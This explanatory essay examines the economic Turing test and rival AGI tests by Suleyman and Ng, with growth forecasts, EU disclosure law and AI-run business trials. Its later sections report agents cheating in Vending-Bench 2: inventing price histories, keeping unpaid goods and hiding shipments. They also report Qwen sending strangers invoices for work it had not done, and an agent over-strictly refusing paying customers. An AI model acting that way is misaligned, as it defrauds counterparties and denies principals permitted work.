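# The economic Turing test: could an AI pass as a human hire?

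## What the economic Turing test asks

The economic Turing test is a proposed way to judge whether an artificial intelligence (AI) can do a person's job. An employer tries out a worker for a month or more without knowing whether it is a person or a machine, then decides whether to hire it. If the employer decides to hire the worker and it turns out to be an AI, the AI has passed for that job. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, popularised the idea in two podcast interviews in June and July 2025. He uses it to judge when the world has "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy and society as much as the industrial revolution did.

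### Turing and Nilsson

The name goes back to a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing, who wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with something people could try. Turing described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that most people now call the Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to pick out the machine. Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. The judge only has to identify the machine, so the conversation doesn't need to be useful.

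Researchers have long argued over whether the Turing test was the right target. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reported complaints that the test is too behavioural, too focused on language and not grounded in the physical world. Nils Nilsson, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, argued that real human-level AI would necessarily mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He therefore proposed an "employment test", in which AI programs have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

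Nilsson meant jobs of every kind. The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, reproduces part of the essay, including a sample list with computer programmer, paralegal, financial examiner, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide and marriage counsellor. People do all of these jobs, so when Nilsson predicted that colleagues would protest that nobody would ever automate them all, he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

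In Nilsson's test, the machine doesn't have to pass as a person, so a dishwashing robot can look like a robot. Nilsson also counted jobs regardless of pay, and the word "acceptably" leaves it unclear who judges the work. Mann's version makes an employer the judge and, like Turing's test, hides the machine's identity.

### Mann's procedure

Mann described the procedure on 12 June 2025 in No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?*, a podcast interview with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. It starts with a market basket, a fixed sample of jobs chosen to represent the economy as a basket of goods represents prices. In the June version, the basket covers 50% of economically valuable tasks. The hiring manager for each job contracts an AI agent for about a month. An agent is a system that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The manager then decides whether to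 hire the worker, and only afterwards learns that it was an AI. If the managers have chosen to hire the machines, transformative AI has arrived.

Five weeks later, on Lenny's Podcast, Mann gave a slightly different account, which the site LifeArchitect.ai transcribed as *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* (2025). In this version, the contract lasts one month or three. An AI passes or fails each role separately, and the results are added up across the basket. The threshold is 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, meaning each job counts in proportion to the total wages paid for it, not the number of people who do it. Mann added that "the exact thresholds don't really matter that much". Past some such point, he expects large effects on world output and employment, though he thinks they would come slowly because institutions are slow to change.

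The shift from tasks to jobs deserves more attention than Mann gave it, because a job combines many tasks. An accountant prepares returns, but also chases clients for receipts and notices when a client's explanation is inconsistent. An AI that could do half of the tasks in every occupation would cover half of all tasks but might still fail every trial, since an employer who contracts for a month wants the whole job done. Even the June version leans towards whole jobs because it involves a hiring decision, but the July wording is clearer because it refers to jobs explicitly.

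In an interview on Lenny's Podcast, Mann said of the economic Turing test, "I didn't come up with this, but I really like ..." He did not say who did. The episode page, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, nonetheless calls it "Ben's" test for knowing when we have achieved AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Mann called AGI a loaded term in the interview and said he now tends to avoid it. The test clearly resembles Nilsson's proposal, but nothing Mann said shows that he had Nilsson in mind.

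### Undetected, or worth hiring?

The economic Turing test can be read as asking whether an employer would hire an AI on the strength of its work. On this reading, the AI's identity is hidden only to keep the employer's feelings about machines from affecting the decision. The test's name more readily suggests a longer version of the imitation game, set in a paid job, in which the AI passes if its employer fails to detect it.

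Mann's words fit the hiring reading much better. The AI passes when the employer chooses to hire it and the new hire "turns out to be a machine". Mann never asks the employer to guess. An AI bookkeeper might chat so naturally that nobody suspects it is a machine, but it will not get the job if it misposts one invoice in twenty. Another might close the month's accounts in four minutes, and its employer might guess the truth on the second day and want to keep it anyway. Turing's judge would have caught this second bookkeeper, but it seems perverse to say that it failed a test of whether it could do the job.

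Even if the test is read as being about hiring, hiding which workers are AIs is still useful because it keeps employers' hopes and prejudices from affecting their decisions, as blinding does in a drug trial. An employer who guesses partway through is no longer judging blind, so a careful organiser would ask employers what they suspected and compare the decisions of those who had guessed with the decisions of those who had not.

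An employer's failure to notice an AI can mean very little, as a North Korean scheme shows. For years, North Korea has used false identities to place workers in remote technology jobs abroad, earning money for the state in defiance of sanctions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes operatives who used Claude to invent career histories, prepare for interviews, get through coding assessments and then do the work. Front-end development, which means building the parts of a website or app that users see, made up 61% of their use of Claude, and other programming and scripting made up 26%. About 80% of their use appeared consistent with having a job at the time. The operatives did not appear able to write code, fix faults or even write a professional message without help, yet they kept their jobs and, by Anthropic's account, delivered work that satisfied their employers. The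 scheme is older than large language models, but its workers used to need years of specialised training, as a shorter account by Anthropic (2025) notes.

Anthropic could see the prompts but not the workplaces, and it relied on public reporting for the claim that some of the employers were Fortune 500 companies. Nothing in its account suggests that the employers noticed Claude. Going unnoticed isn't enough to pass the economic Turing test, however, and in each case a person held the job. That person took the assignments, decided what to ask Claude, passed on the answers, and came back with the next problem when something broke.

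The work in this case was apparently good enough, so the case does not show an AI escaping notice while doing bad work. It also raises a problem for a loose version of the hiring reading, because the employers were content with output that came largely from Claude, yet Claude might not have been able to hold the job by itself. For Mann's procedure to work, the agent under contract must do the job alone, without a person choosing its tasks and catching its mistakes, a condition he leaves implicit.

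### Weighting jobs by money

The test combines an AI's passes and failures across jobs into a single figure. In Mann's July wording, that figure is the total wages in the jobs the AI has passed for, divided by the total wages in the whole basket of jobs.

| Job | Workers | Salary | Total wages | Share of wages | Share of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 25 | $160,000 | $4 million | 50% | 25% |
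| Nurse | 25 | $80,000 | $2 million | 25% | 25% |
| Shop worker | 50 | $40,000 | $2 million | 25% | 50% |

An AI that passes only as an engineer covers $4 million of the town's $8 million in wages, or 50%. That reaches Mann's threshold, although three quarters of the town's workers do jobs that the AI cannot hold. Nilsson's fraction, which counts job titles, would put the same AI at one in three. A different AI that passed as a nurse and as a shop worker but failed as an engineer would also score 50% on Mann's measure, and it could do the jobs of three times as many people. Weighting jobs by wages suits Mann's interest in the size of the economic change, but it makes the score a poor guide to how many people's jobs an AI could do.

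Another problem, which Mann does not discuss, is that a capable AI may itself change wages. If competition from the AI pushed engineers' pay down to $80,000, the town's wage bill would fall to $6 million and the engineers' share of it to a third. The AI's score would then drop from 50% to 33%, even though the AI had not got worse. Statisticians who track inflation face a similar problem and often handle it by fixing the weights at their levels in a chosen base year. The test would need a similar rule.

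### What Mann leaves open

Mann was describing an idea in conversation, so he didn't give a protocol. Anyone running the test would have to settle several questions he left open, and some of them could change the result.

An employer deciding whether to hire is always comparing the candidate with some alternative, which Mann does not specify. It might be the person who last held the job, the best of the other applicants, or leaving the job unfilled. He also does not say what the AI costs. A manager might turn down a mediocre worker at $80,000 a year and gladly keep the same worker at $2,000, in which case the trial has measured price as much as ability. It also matters whether the human rival may use AI. If so, the test gets harder with every new model, because the model improves the rival as well as the candidate.

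A single hire proves little, because some managers keep poor contractors and let good ones go. If an AI had only a 10% chance of being kept on at any one firm, and its makers tried it at ten firms, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one would keep it. Mann said in the July interview that the same request to Claude sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so it is worth asking again. Retrying makes sense for a user, but it would inflate the result of a test. A fairer measure would compare how often employers keep the AI with how often they keep human contractors in the same job, under the same conditions. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 60% from a rate of 40% takes roughly a hundred contracts on each side for each job in the basket.

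Mann doesn't explicitly limit the basket to desk work, while Nilsson deliberately included dishwashers and roofers' helpers. Including physical jobs is a problem because no employer will mistake a robot in the kitchen for a person. But leaving them out can raise an AI's score. Of the three jobs in the imaginary town, only engineering is easy to do remotely, so a basket of remote jobs would contain only the engineers, and the AI that scored 50% would score 100%.

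The law may be the hardest obstacle, at least in the European Union. Under the Union's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them to inform those people that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires this disclosure by the first interaction at the latest. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that an amending law that took effect a few days earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but left the duty to disclose unchanged. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

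An AI contractor probably could not use an exception to avoid disclosure. In its published answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission includes AI agents among the systems covered and professionals among the people entitled to know, and it wants the exception for obvious cases read narrowly. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, as summarized in the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), agents must disclose at every new interaction that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. An AI contractor in Paris would thus have to tell the manager in its first message that it is an AI. Article 50 makes no exception for employers who agree in advance not to be told.

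According to Orrick, the duty does not apply to AI output that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the recipient's main contact. But a test run this way would put a person between the AI and the employer, as in the North Korean case, so it would not show whether the AI can do the job alone. The Act also exempts systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. This exemption might cover an agent built for that purpose, but it is unlikely to cover a commercial product such as Claude. A separate exemption for testing before release does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

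An organiser could instead run the test outside the Union, provided nobody used the AI's output inside it, or could tell the employers about the AI. An open trial would be pointless if the test is about detection, but still worth running if it is about hiring. A refusal would be hard to interpret, though, because the manager might have rejected the work or simply not wanted a machine.

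## Does passing it mean AI has become transformative?

An employer's choice to hire an AI shows that the AI can do one job at one firm, but Mann argues that once AI passes for half of money-weighted jobs, it has become transformative. His argument starts from the problem that people use "AGI" differently. Some mean AI that matches an average person, while others mean AI that matches an expert or can do everything anyone can. Two people can therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. They are more likely to agree on whether the economy and society are changing.

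A hiring decision also measures usefulness more directly than an exam does. Exams tend to leave out much of what makes a colleague valuable, such as remembering what a client wanted last week or noticing that the instructions make no sense. A manager who has worked with someone for a month has seen all of this and has to decide whether it is worth paying for. The decision matters more when the worker is an AI, because the developer can run as many copies as its computers allow. Managers might well notice such an AI before it showed up in the figures for economic output, so Mann treats a pass as "the start of a new era", with the effects to follow.

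This is a strong case for the test as a measure of ability. The weakness is that Mann defines transformative AI by its effect on the economy but measures it by its performance in a trial.

### Ability and effect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also dislikes the term "AGI" and writes about "powerful AI" instead. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer as a remote worker does. It takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would, asking for clarification as necessary". This defines powerful AI by its abilities, so a system could qualify even if nobody ever used it. The definition also sets a higher bar than Mann's test, since most jobs don't require that level of intelligence.

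In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A perfect artificial employee would not meet this definition if nobody hired it, while an AI that only designed new materials could meet it without resembling an employee. Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra used the term for AI that drives growth in world output to about 20–30% a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*.

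In the July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, Mann also said that if world growth rose above about 10% a year, from about 3% now, "something really crazy must have happened". At 3% a year the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 10% in about seven. Mann offered this as another way to recognise the arrival of transformative AI, but didn't say what to conclude if only one of the two signs appeared. If AI passed the test for half of all jobs while growth stayed at 4%, transformative AI would have arrived by that measure but not, or not yet, by Mann's own definition.

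### What the forecasts are about

The episode notes for Lenny's Podcast advertise a discussion of the economic Turing test as a sign of AGI, "and why it's likely coming by 2027-2028". In the interview, however, Mann's date was for "some kind of superintelligence", which he gave a 50% chance by about 2028. The term usually means AI far better than people at nearly everything. He was deferring to AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, and said their estimate had already slipped to 2028. He returned to the test only when the interviewer asked how to define the moment, and then spoke of AI passing for "some sufficient number of jobs".

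Mann does not seem to have published a new date since, but AI 2027 updated its forecast at the end of 2025 with a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding a few years later than the original did.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a far longer estimate in 2025, with a median of about 20 years until AI can do all remote work. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (2025), a series of LessWrong forum posts by a pseudonymous engineer, quotes part of his reasoning. Erdil expects AI to speed up its own progress mainly by automating many kinds of work, with the proceeds invested in chips and other physical capital, and less by improving its own software. Chip factories and power stations take time to build. But Erdil's estimate is for all remote work, while Mann's threshold is half of wages, so AI could reach that threshold many years earlier without proving Erdil wrong.

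Few later forecasts concern anything like a whole job. One that comes close is in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 10,980 American adults on when AI would be able to run a small online business, with no employees, as well as a skilled professional could. About 19% thought it already could, 52% expected it by 2030, and 32% said never. Because the respondents were members of the general public, their answers are better evidence of what people expect than of what will happen.

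### Capable AI that firms don't use

The most serious objection to Mann's inference is that an AI may be able to do a job and still not be hired for it. Firms can be slow to change, regulators can forbid the change, and customers may not trust a machine. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, stressed such obstacles in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (March 2025). He predicted that the US economy would be growing by 3–5% a year in ten years, compared with about 2.2% at the time. He expected a small part of the economy to grow very fast while large parts, such as healthcare, moved slowly. Anthropic still sent people to sell Claude, he said, even though Claude could probably write the sales pitch, because people want to do business with people. He also saw a high chance of a political movement to protect human jobs.

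Clark was cautious partly because he doubted that AI would soon cope with the physical world, though he admitted that he had consistently underestimated AI progress. However, faster progress would not by itself make hospitals adopt AI sooner. By September 2026, Clark expected the technology to keep improving very fast but to spread more slowly than most people assume, according to *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026).

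The research in that headline is the paper by Korinek and colleagues, who treat ability and adoption as separate quantities. They multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of those tasks for which people actually use it. The result is the share of all tasks done with AI, which they combine with the productivity gain on each task to work out growth. They present three scenarios for the United States in 2030:

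| Scenario | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those where people use it | All tasks done with AI | GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 15.4% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly by itself, but people still do most knowledge work without it. If the work AI could do made up whole jobs rather than parts of jobs, and the test's basket contained only desk jobs, AI would be close to passing Mann's test. Yet US growth would be 5.4%, faster than in any year of the 1990s dot-com boom but only about half of Mann's figure for the world. Adoption matters just as much in the extreme scenario. If firms used that scenario's AI for a fifth of what it could do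 instead of three fifths, the direct boost to productivity would fall by two thirds. In mid-2026, by the paper's estimate, people were using AI for only about a tenth of the work it could affect.

The scenarios are presented as illustrations, with no probabilities attached. They leave out robots and any fall in spending by people who lose their jobs. Some economists who reviewed a draft saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. More than one reviewer said Anthropic might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

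One of those reviewers, Ben Moll, has argued publicly with Alex Imas, another economist, against forecasts of double-digit growth in the next decade. Nolan lists five conditions that Moll thinks such growth would require. Automation would have to spread faster than it ever has, people would have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. The world would also have to avoid a major AI-related cyber incident that damaged trust and investment, and AI would have to start improving itself through automated research. Moll suspects that people inside AI companies are extrapolating from their own corner of the economy.

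Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet between Moll and a group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 on such growth against $240,000, odds that imply a 20% chance.

Many economists expect a smaller effect, even if AI improves very quickly. Those surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress by 2030. In that scenario, they expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They also expected roughly 10 million fewer jobs, so a society could change a great deal without growth coming near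 Mann's 10%.

Mann remarks that institutions are slow, but he could give a stronger reply. Firms often had to reorganise before they benefited from earlier technologies. An AI that passes his test is closer to a drop-in replacement, which can take over a person's job without anyone redesigning the job. The manager has already worked with it for a month and wants to keep it, which removes part of the adoption problem. But the manager chose it without knowing that it was a machine. The test ends when the manager finds out, which is when worries about liability, regulation and customers' trust begin. A pass is therefore good evidence that firms want the work, but much weaker evidence that they will soon buy it from a machine.

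### Half of all jobs, slowly

Even full adoption need not cause a break in the growth trend, because it might take a very long time. ParrotRobot points out that more than half of people in England once worked in agriculture. Over generations, machines took over most of that work and the country became much richer. Similarly, people might build more and more software over 50 years until it could do half of today's jobs, without ever feeling that AGI had arrived.

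Economists have a more general reason to expect slow change, which they call weak links. Most products need many tasks, so when some become almost free, the others are still bottlenecks. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes a paper on this by Chad Jones, who also co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, and Christopher Tonetti. Their figures suggest that output will be 4% higher by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

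Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a model that also includes bottlenecks. Even after they added cautious investors and workers who cannot move to other tasks, world growth in the model reached 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. By that estimate, growth could reach Mann's 10% before AI could do half of all work. But the estimate deserves some suspicion. With its standard settings, the model gave growth of 23% for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It also leaves out the time new technologies take to spread.

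AI's effect on growth depends heavily on how quickly it takes over tasks. Suppose that an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and that AI comes to do half of them at no cost. The workers move to the other half, and output doubles but rises no further. Spread over 50 years, that doubling adds about 1.4% a year to growth. Over five years, it adds about 15% a year. The AI's final score on Mann's test is 50% in both cases, so the score cannot distinguish an upheaval from ordinary progress. Repeating the trials every year could distinguish them, because a rise from 10% to 50% in three years would support Mann's conclusion far better than the 50% alone.

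### A basket that moves

An AI that lowers wages in the jobs it can do also lowers its own score. In the imaginary town, if the engineers' wage bill fell from $4 million to $1 million while everyone else's stayed at $4 million, the AI's score would drop from 50% to 20%, and it would fail the test because its effect on the town was so large.

The effect could be large enough to matter in a real economy. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, knowledge workers earn about 62% of all wages before AI. In the extreme scenario, their total wages end up 31% lower than they would have been without AI, while other workers' total wages rise by nearly the same dollar amount. Knowledge workers' share of wages falls to about 43%. An AI that could hold all of their jobs would start above Mann's threshold and end up below it, even as the economy grew by about 15% a year.

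The remedy is still to fix the weights at a date before AI had much effect on pay. ParrotRobot would instead count AI as doing most valuable work only if that remained true after the economy had adjusted. Farm machines do work that once occupied half of England, but nobody would say that they do half of the country's valuable work today. Another LessWrong user replied with a thought experiment in which someone in 1800, wanting to know how much farm machinery will matter, calls the year 2025 and asks what share of the economy it makes up. The share is tiny, much like that of top hats, and the caller wrongly concludes that farm machinery will be as unimportant as top hats.

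The reply is right for Mann's purpose, because he wants to know whether AI will transform the economy that exists now. Prices and jobs from 2024, the base year that Korinek and colleagues use, would work well enough. A basket fixed in 2024 would slowly go out of date as new jobs appeared, so an organiser might also publish a score with current weights. That score would measure how much of the remaining paid human work AI could take over next.

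## Rival tests by Mustafa Suleyman and Andrew Ng

Mann's test depends on an employer's decision. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, had earlier proposed the Modern Turing Test, which involves no employer. In it, an AI starts with some money and has to make a great deal more. In January 2026, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a test in which the AI still does a job but doesn't have to pass as human.

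### A million dollars from $100,000

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023) argued that chatbots had passed Turing's test, or almost had, and that this showed little about what AI could do. To pass his replacement, an AI must carry out the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A person could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. According to Fortune (2023), Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* contains much the same test, in which the AI devises an original product, plans an online business, finds manufacturers and lists the item for sale.

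Suleyman doesn't say how much human approval his test allows. If the AI proposes twenty products and a person picks the one that sells, that person has done some of the most valuable work, much as the North Korean operatives did by deciding what to ask Claude.

The phrase "make $1 million" is also ambiguous. An agent that bought $100,000 of goods, sold them at cost and did this ten times would have $1 million in sales and no profit. Fortune described the test as turning the seed money into $1 million, which is far harder. Suleyman's wording has varied. The World Economic Forum (2024) quoted a version in which the AI only had to invent, make and sell a product "to make a profit". Agarwal (2026) reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* that by January 2026 Suleyman had restored the dollar amounts and added a condition, asking whether an agent could "legally" turn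 $100,000 into $1 million.

Suleyman says an AI that passed his test would have reached "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between today's AI and AGI in which AI can achieve complicated goals in the world with little oversight. He expects such systems to run large parts of business with a small team of human managers, and also to help win elections and take enemy territory. Running a successful online shop would be weak evidence that an AI could help with elections or war.

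His test differs from Mann's in several ways:

| | Mann | Suleyman |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | An employer | Customers, through what they buy |
| What counts as success | The employer chooses to hire the AI | $100,000 becomes $1 million |
| Must the AI go unidentified? | Yes, until the decision | No |
| How long it lasts | One to three months | "A few months" |
| What it covers | A basket of jobs | One online retail venture |

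Suleyman's test doesn't require anyone to mistake the AI for a person, so it avoids the legal trouble that Mann's runs into in Europe. An AI shopkeeper could tell every customer that it is an AI and still pass. It doesn't need an employer's trust either. But the test covers only one unusual line of work. An AI might do every desk job in Mann's basket and never make $1 million, since very few office workers could do so. When Suleyman's idea first appeared, Hackaday (2023) similarly complained that most people aren't intelligent by his measure.

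### Profit and luck

The main weakness of a profit test is that an AI can pass by luck. Suppose that an AI has no commercial skill, but one in every hundred of its ventures reaches $1 million anyway because the product happens to catch on. The chance that 300 such ventures all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one pass is about 95%. A single company would have to risk $30 million to make that many attempts. But once thousands of people have set agents to work on their own shops, a few owners will make a fortune, and we will hear only from them.

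Suleyman's test gives the agent a few months to turn $100,000 into $1 million, and this deadline favours gamblers. Hackaday suggested that a spreadsheet that picked mutual funds could also pass, given enough time. The deadline rules that out, because money growing at 7% a year takes 34 years to increase tenfold. But very few careful investments grow tenfold in a few months, while an agent that staked everything on a fair bet paying ten times the stake would succeed one time in ten. The instruction to sell things online rules out betting at a casino, but the agent could still make a reckless choice of product. Losing all $100,000 and making a profit of $50,000 both count as failures, so the agent has no reason to prefer the profit.

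As with Mann's test, repeated trials and a human comparison group would fix much of this, provided the organiser announced the number of trials in advance and published every result. The comparison group would also address Hackaday's complaint, because the AI would only have to match the success rate of people with the same money, tools and deadline, even if that rate was low.

The test would be expensive to run. If people succeeded 1% of the time and the AI 5%, an organiser would need about 285 ventures from each to tell them apart reliably, with some $57 million at stake. Researchers have mostly compared average profits on small stakes instead, which is cheaper.

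### AIs in charge of businesses

Nobody has documented an AI meeting Suleyman's terms. Most of the closest trials come from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses. It began with Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Petersson (2025) found in *Vending-Bench* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because the agent misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops from which it rarely recovered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet once tried to contact the FBI after concluding that its bank account had been hacked, according to a Japanese summary of Andon Labs' work by technews (2026), *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*.

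In the harder second version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge it or go out of business, deliveries run late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

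Astra multiplied its money by 31, while Suleyman's test requires only a factor of ten. But Astra had a year, its customers were simulated, and $500 is much easier to multiply than $100,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

Some of the agents also cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from suppliers. A test that measured only the bank balance would reward this cheating, so Suleyman's requirement that the AI act "legally" is important.

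Real customers proved more difficult. In Project Vend, Anthropic let Andon Labs put a vending machine in its office for Claude to run. Early on, technews reports, Claude gave stock away, turned down good deals and imagined it had a body. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says that the first phase failed to make a profit because mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once, so it's unclear which changes helped. By the end of 2025, according to technews, the best models could run vending machines at a profit.

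That success has not yet carried over to larger businesses. In April 2026 Andon Labs put one agent in charge of a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. Both were still losing money in September, partly because of high rents and the wages of their human staff. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which links to a report by the local news site SFGate, describes the shop as having no customers and nothing useful. A shop that pays rent is harder to run profitably than the online business Suleyman has in mind, so these losses are weaker evidence about his test than a trial in online retail would be.

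Andon Labs published such a trial on 5 December 2026. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each thought up and ran five real online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the terms. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not approach strangers to sell to them, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money:

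| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. Fable took in about 41 cents for every dollar it spent, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. About 1.7% of clicks on its adverts led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

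Astra came first by doing very little. It read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, and it refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, a kind of approval that Suleyman leaves to a person. It had calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, a conclusion that Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Yet an agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses on the leaderboard. Unlike an all-or-nothing target of $1 million, which rewards recklessness, ranking by average profit rewards timidity.

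The trial allowed three days and $1,000, far less than the few months and $100,000 in Suleyman's test, so it doesn't prove that these models would fail his test. A new shop run by a person might also lose money in its first three days, and Andon Labs reported no human group for comparison. Still, the agents fell far short of the tenfold gain Suleyman asks for.

An earlier trial had looser rules and worse behaviour. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing and used about $2,800 of computing. Most chose to sleep for more than half the time. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. If the strangers had paid, Qwen would have turned its $300 into about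 forty times as much and would have seemed very successful judged by its bank balance alone.

### Suleyman's forecasts

In July 2023 Suleyman wrote that something like a pass "could be as little as two years away", though he didn't firmly predict it. None had come by mid-2025. In December 2025 he expected agents to pass within two years, according to a summary of the podcast *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). By February 2026 he expected models to meet the test "this year", according to Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026), an unsigned summary of his *Financial Times* interview that month. With about three weeks of 2026 left, the best public evidence comes from 15 small businesses, all of which lost money.

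Suleyman made a separate forecast about professional work in the same interview. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he predicted human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks, and thought AI would fully automate most work done at a computer within 12 to 18 months. That deadline falls between February and August 2027. On 7 December 2026 he allowed more time. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that AI would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. Failure on the $1 million test wouldn't refute the forecast about professional work, because an AI might draft contracts and prepare accounts better than most professionals but be unable to find a product that strangers want to buy.

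### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

Ng's proposal is much closer to Mann's, because it tests whether an AI can do a job. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) complains that AGI has become a term of hype. The public takes it to mean computers that can do most or all knowledge work, while companies that promise it within a few quarters usually mean something much less demanding. He has seen the confusion put students off whole fields of study and lead chief executives to misjudge what AI will soon be able to do.

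In Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, the subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom, but no webcam. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. For instance, the judge might train it as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

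In Ng's test, the judge keeps the task secret beforehand because, Ng argues, developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test they can see, and a fixed set of questions measures only a narrow part of intelligence. He wants the judge to have as much freedom as Turing's, who could ask anything. Mann's test lacks this protection because a developer who knew which jobs were in the basket could train an AI for exactly those. Ng also specifies whom the AI must match, which Mann doesn't.

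But a judge can learn less about a worker in a few days than in Mann's month. The judge also doesn't have to pay for the work, and people tend to be more lenient when they aren't paying.

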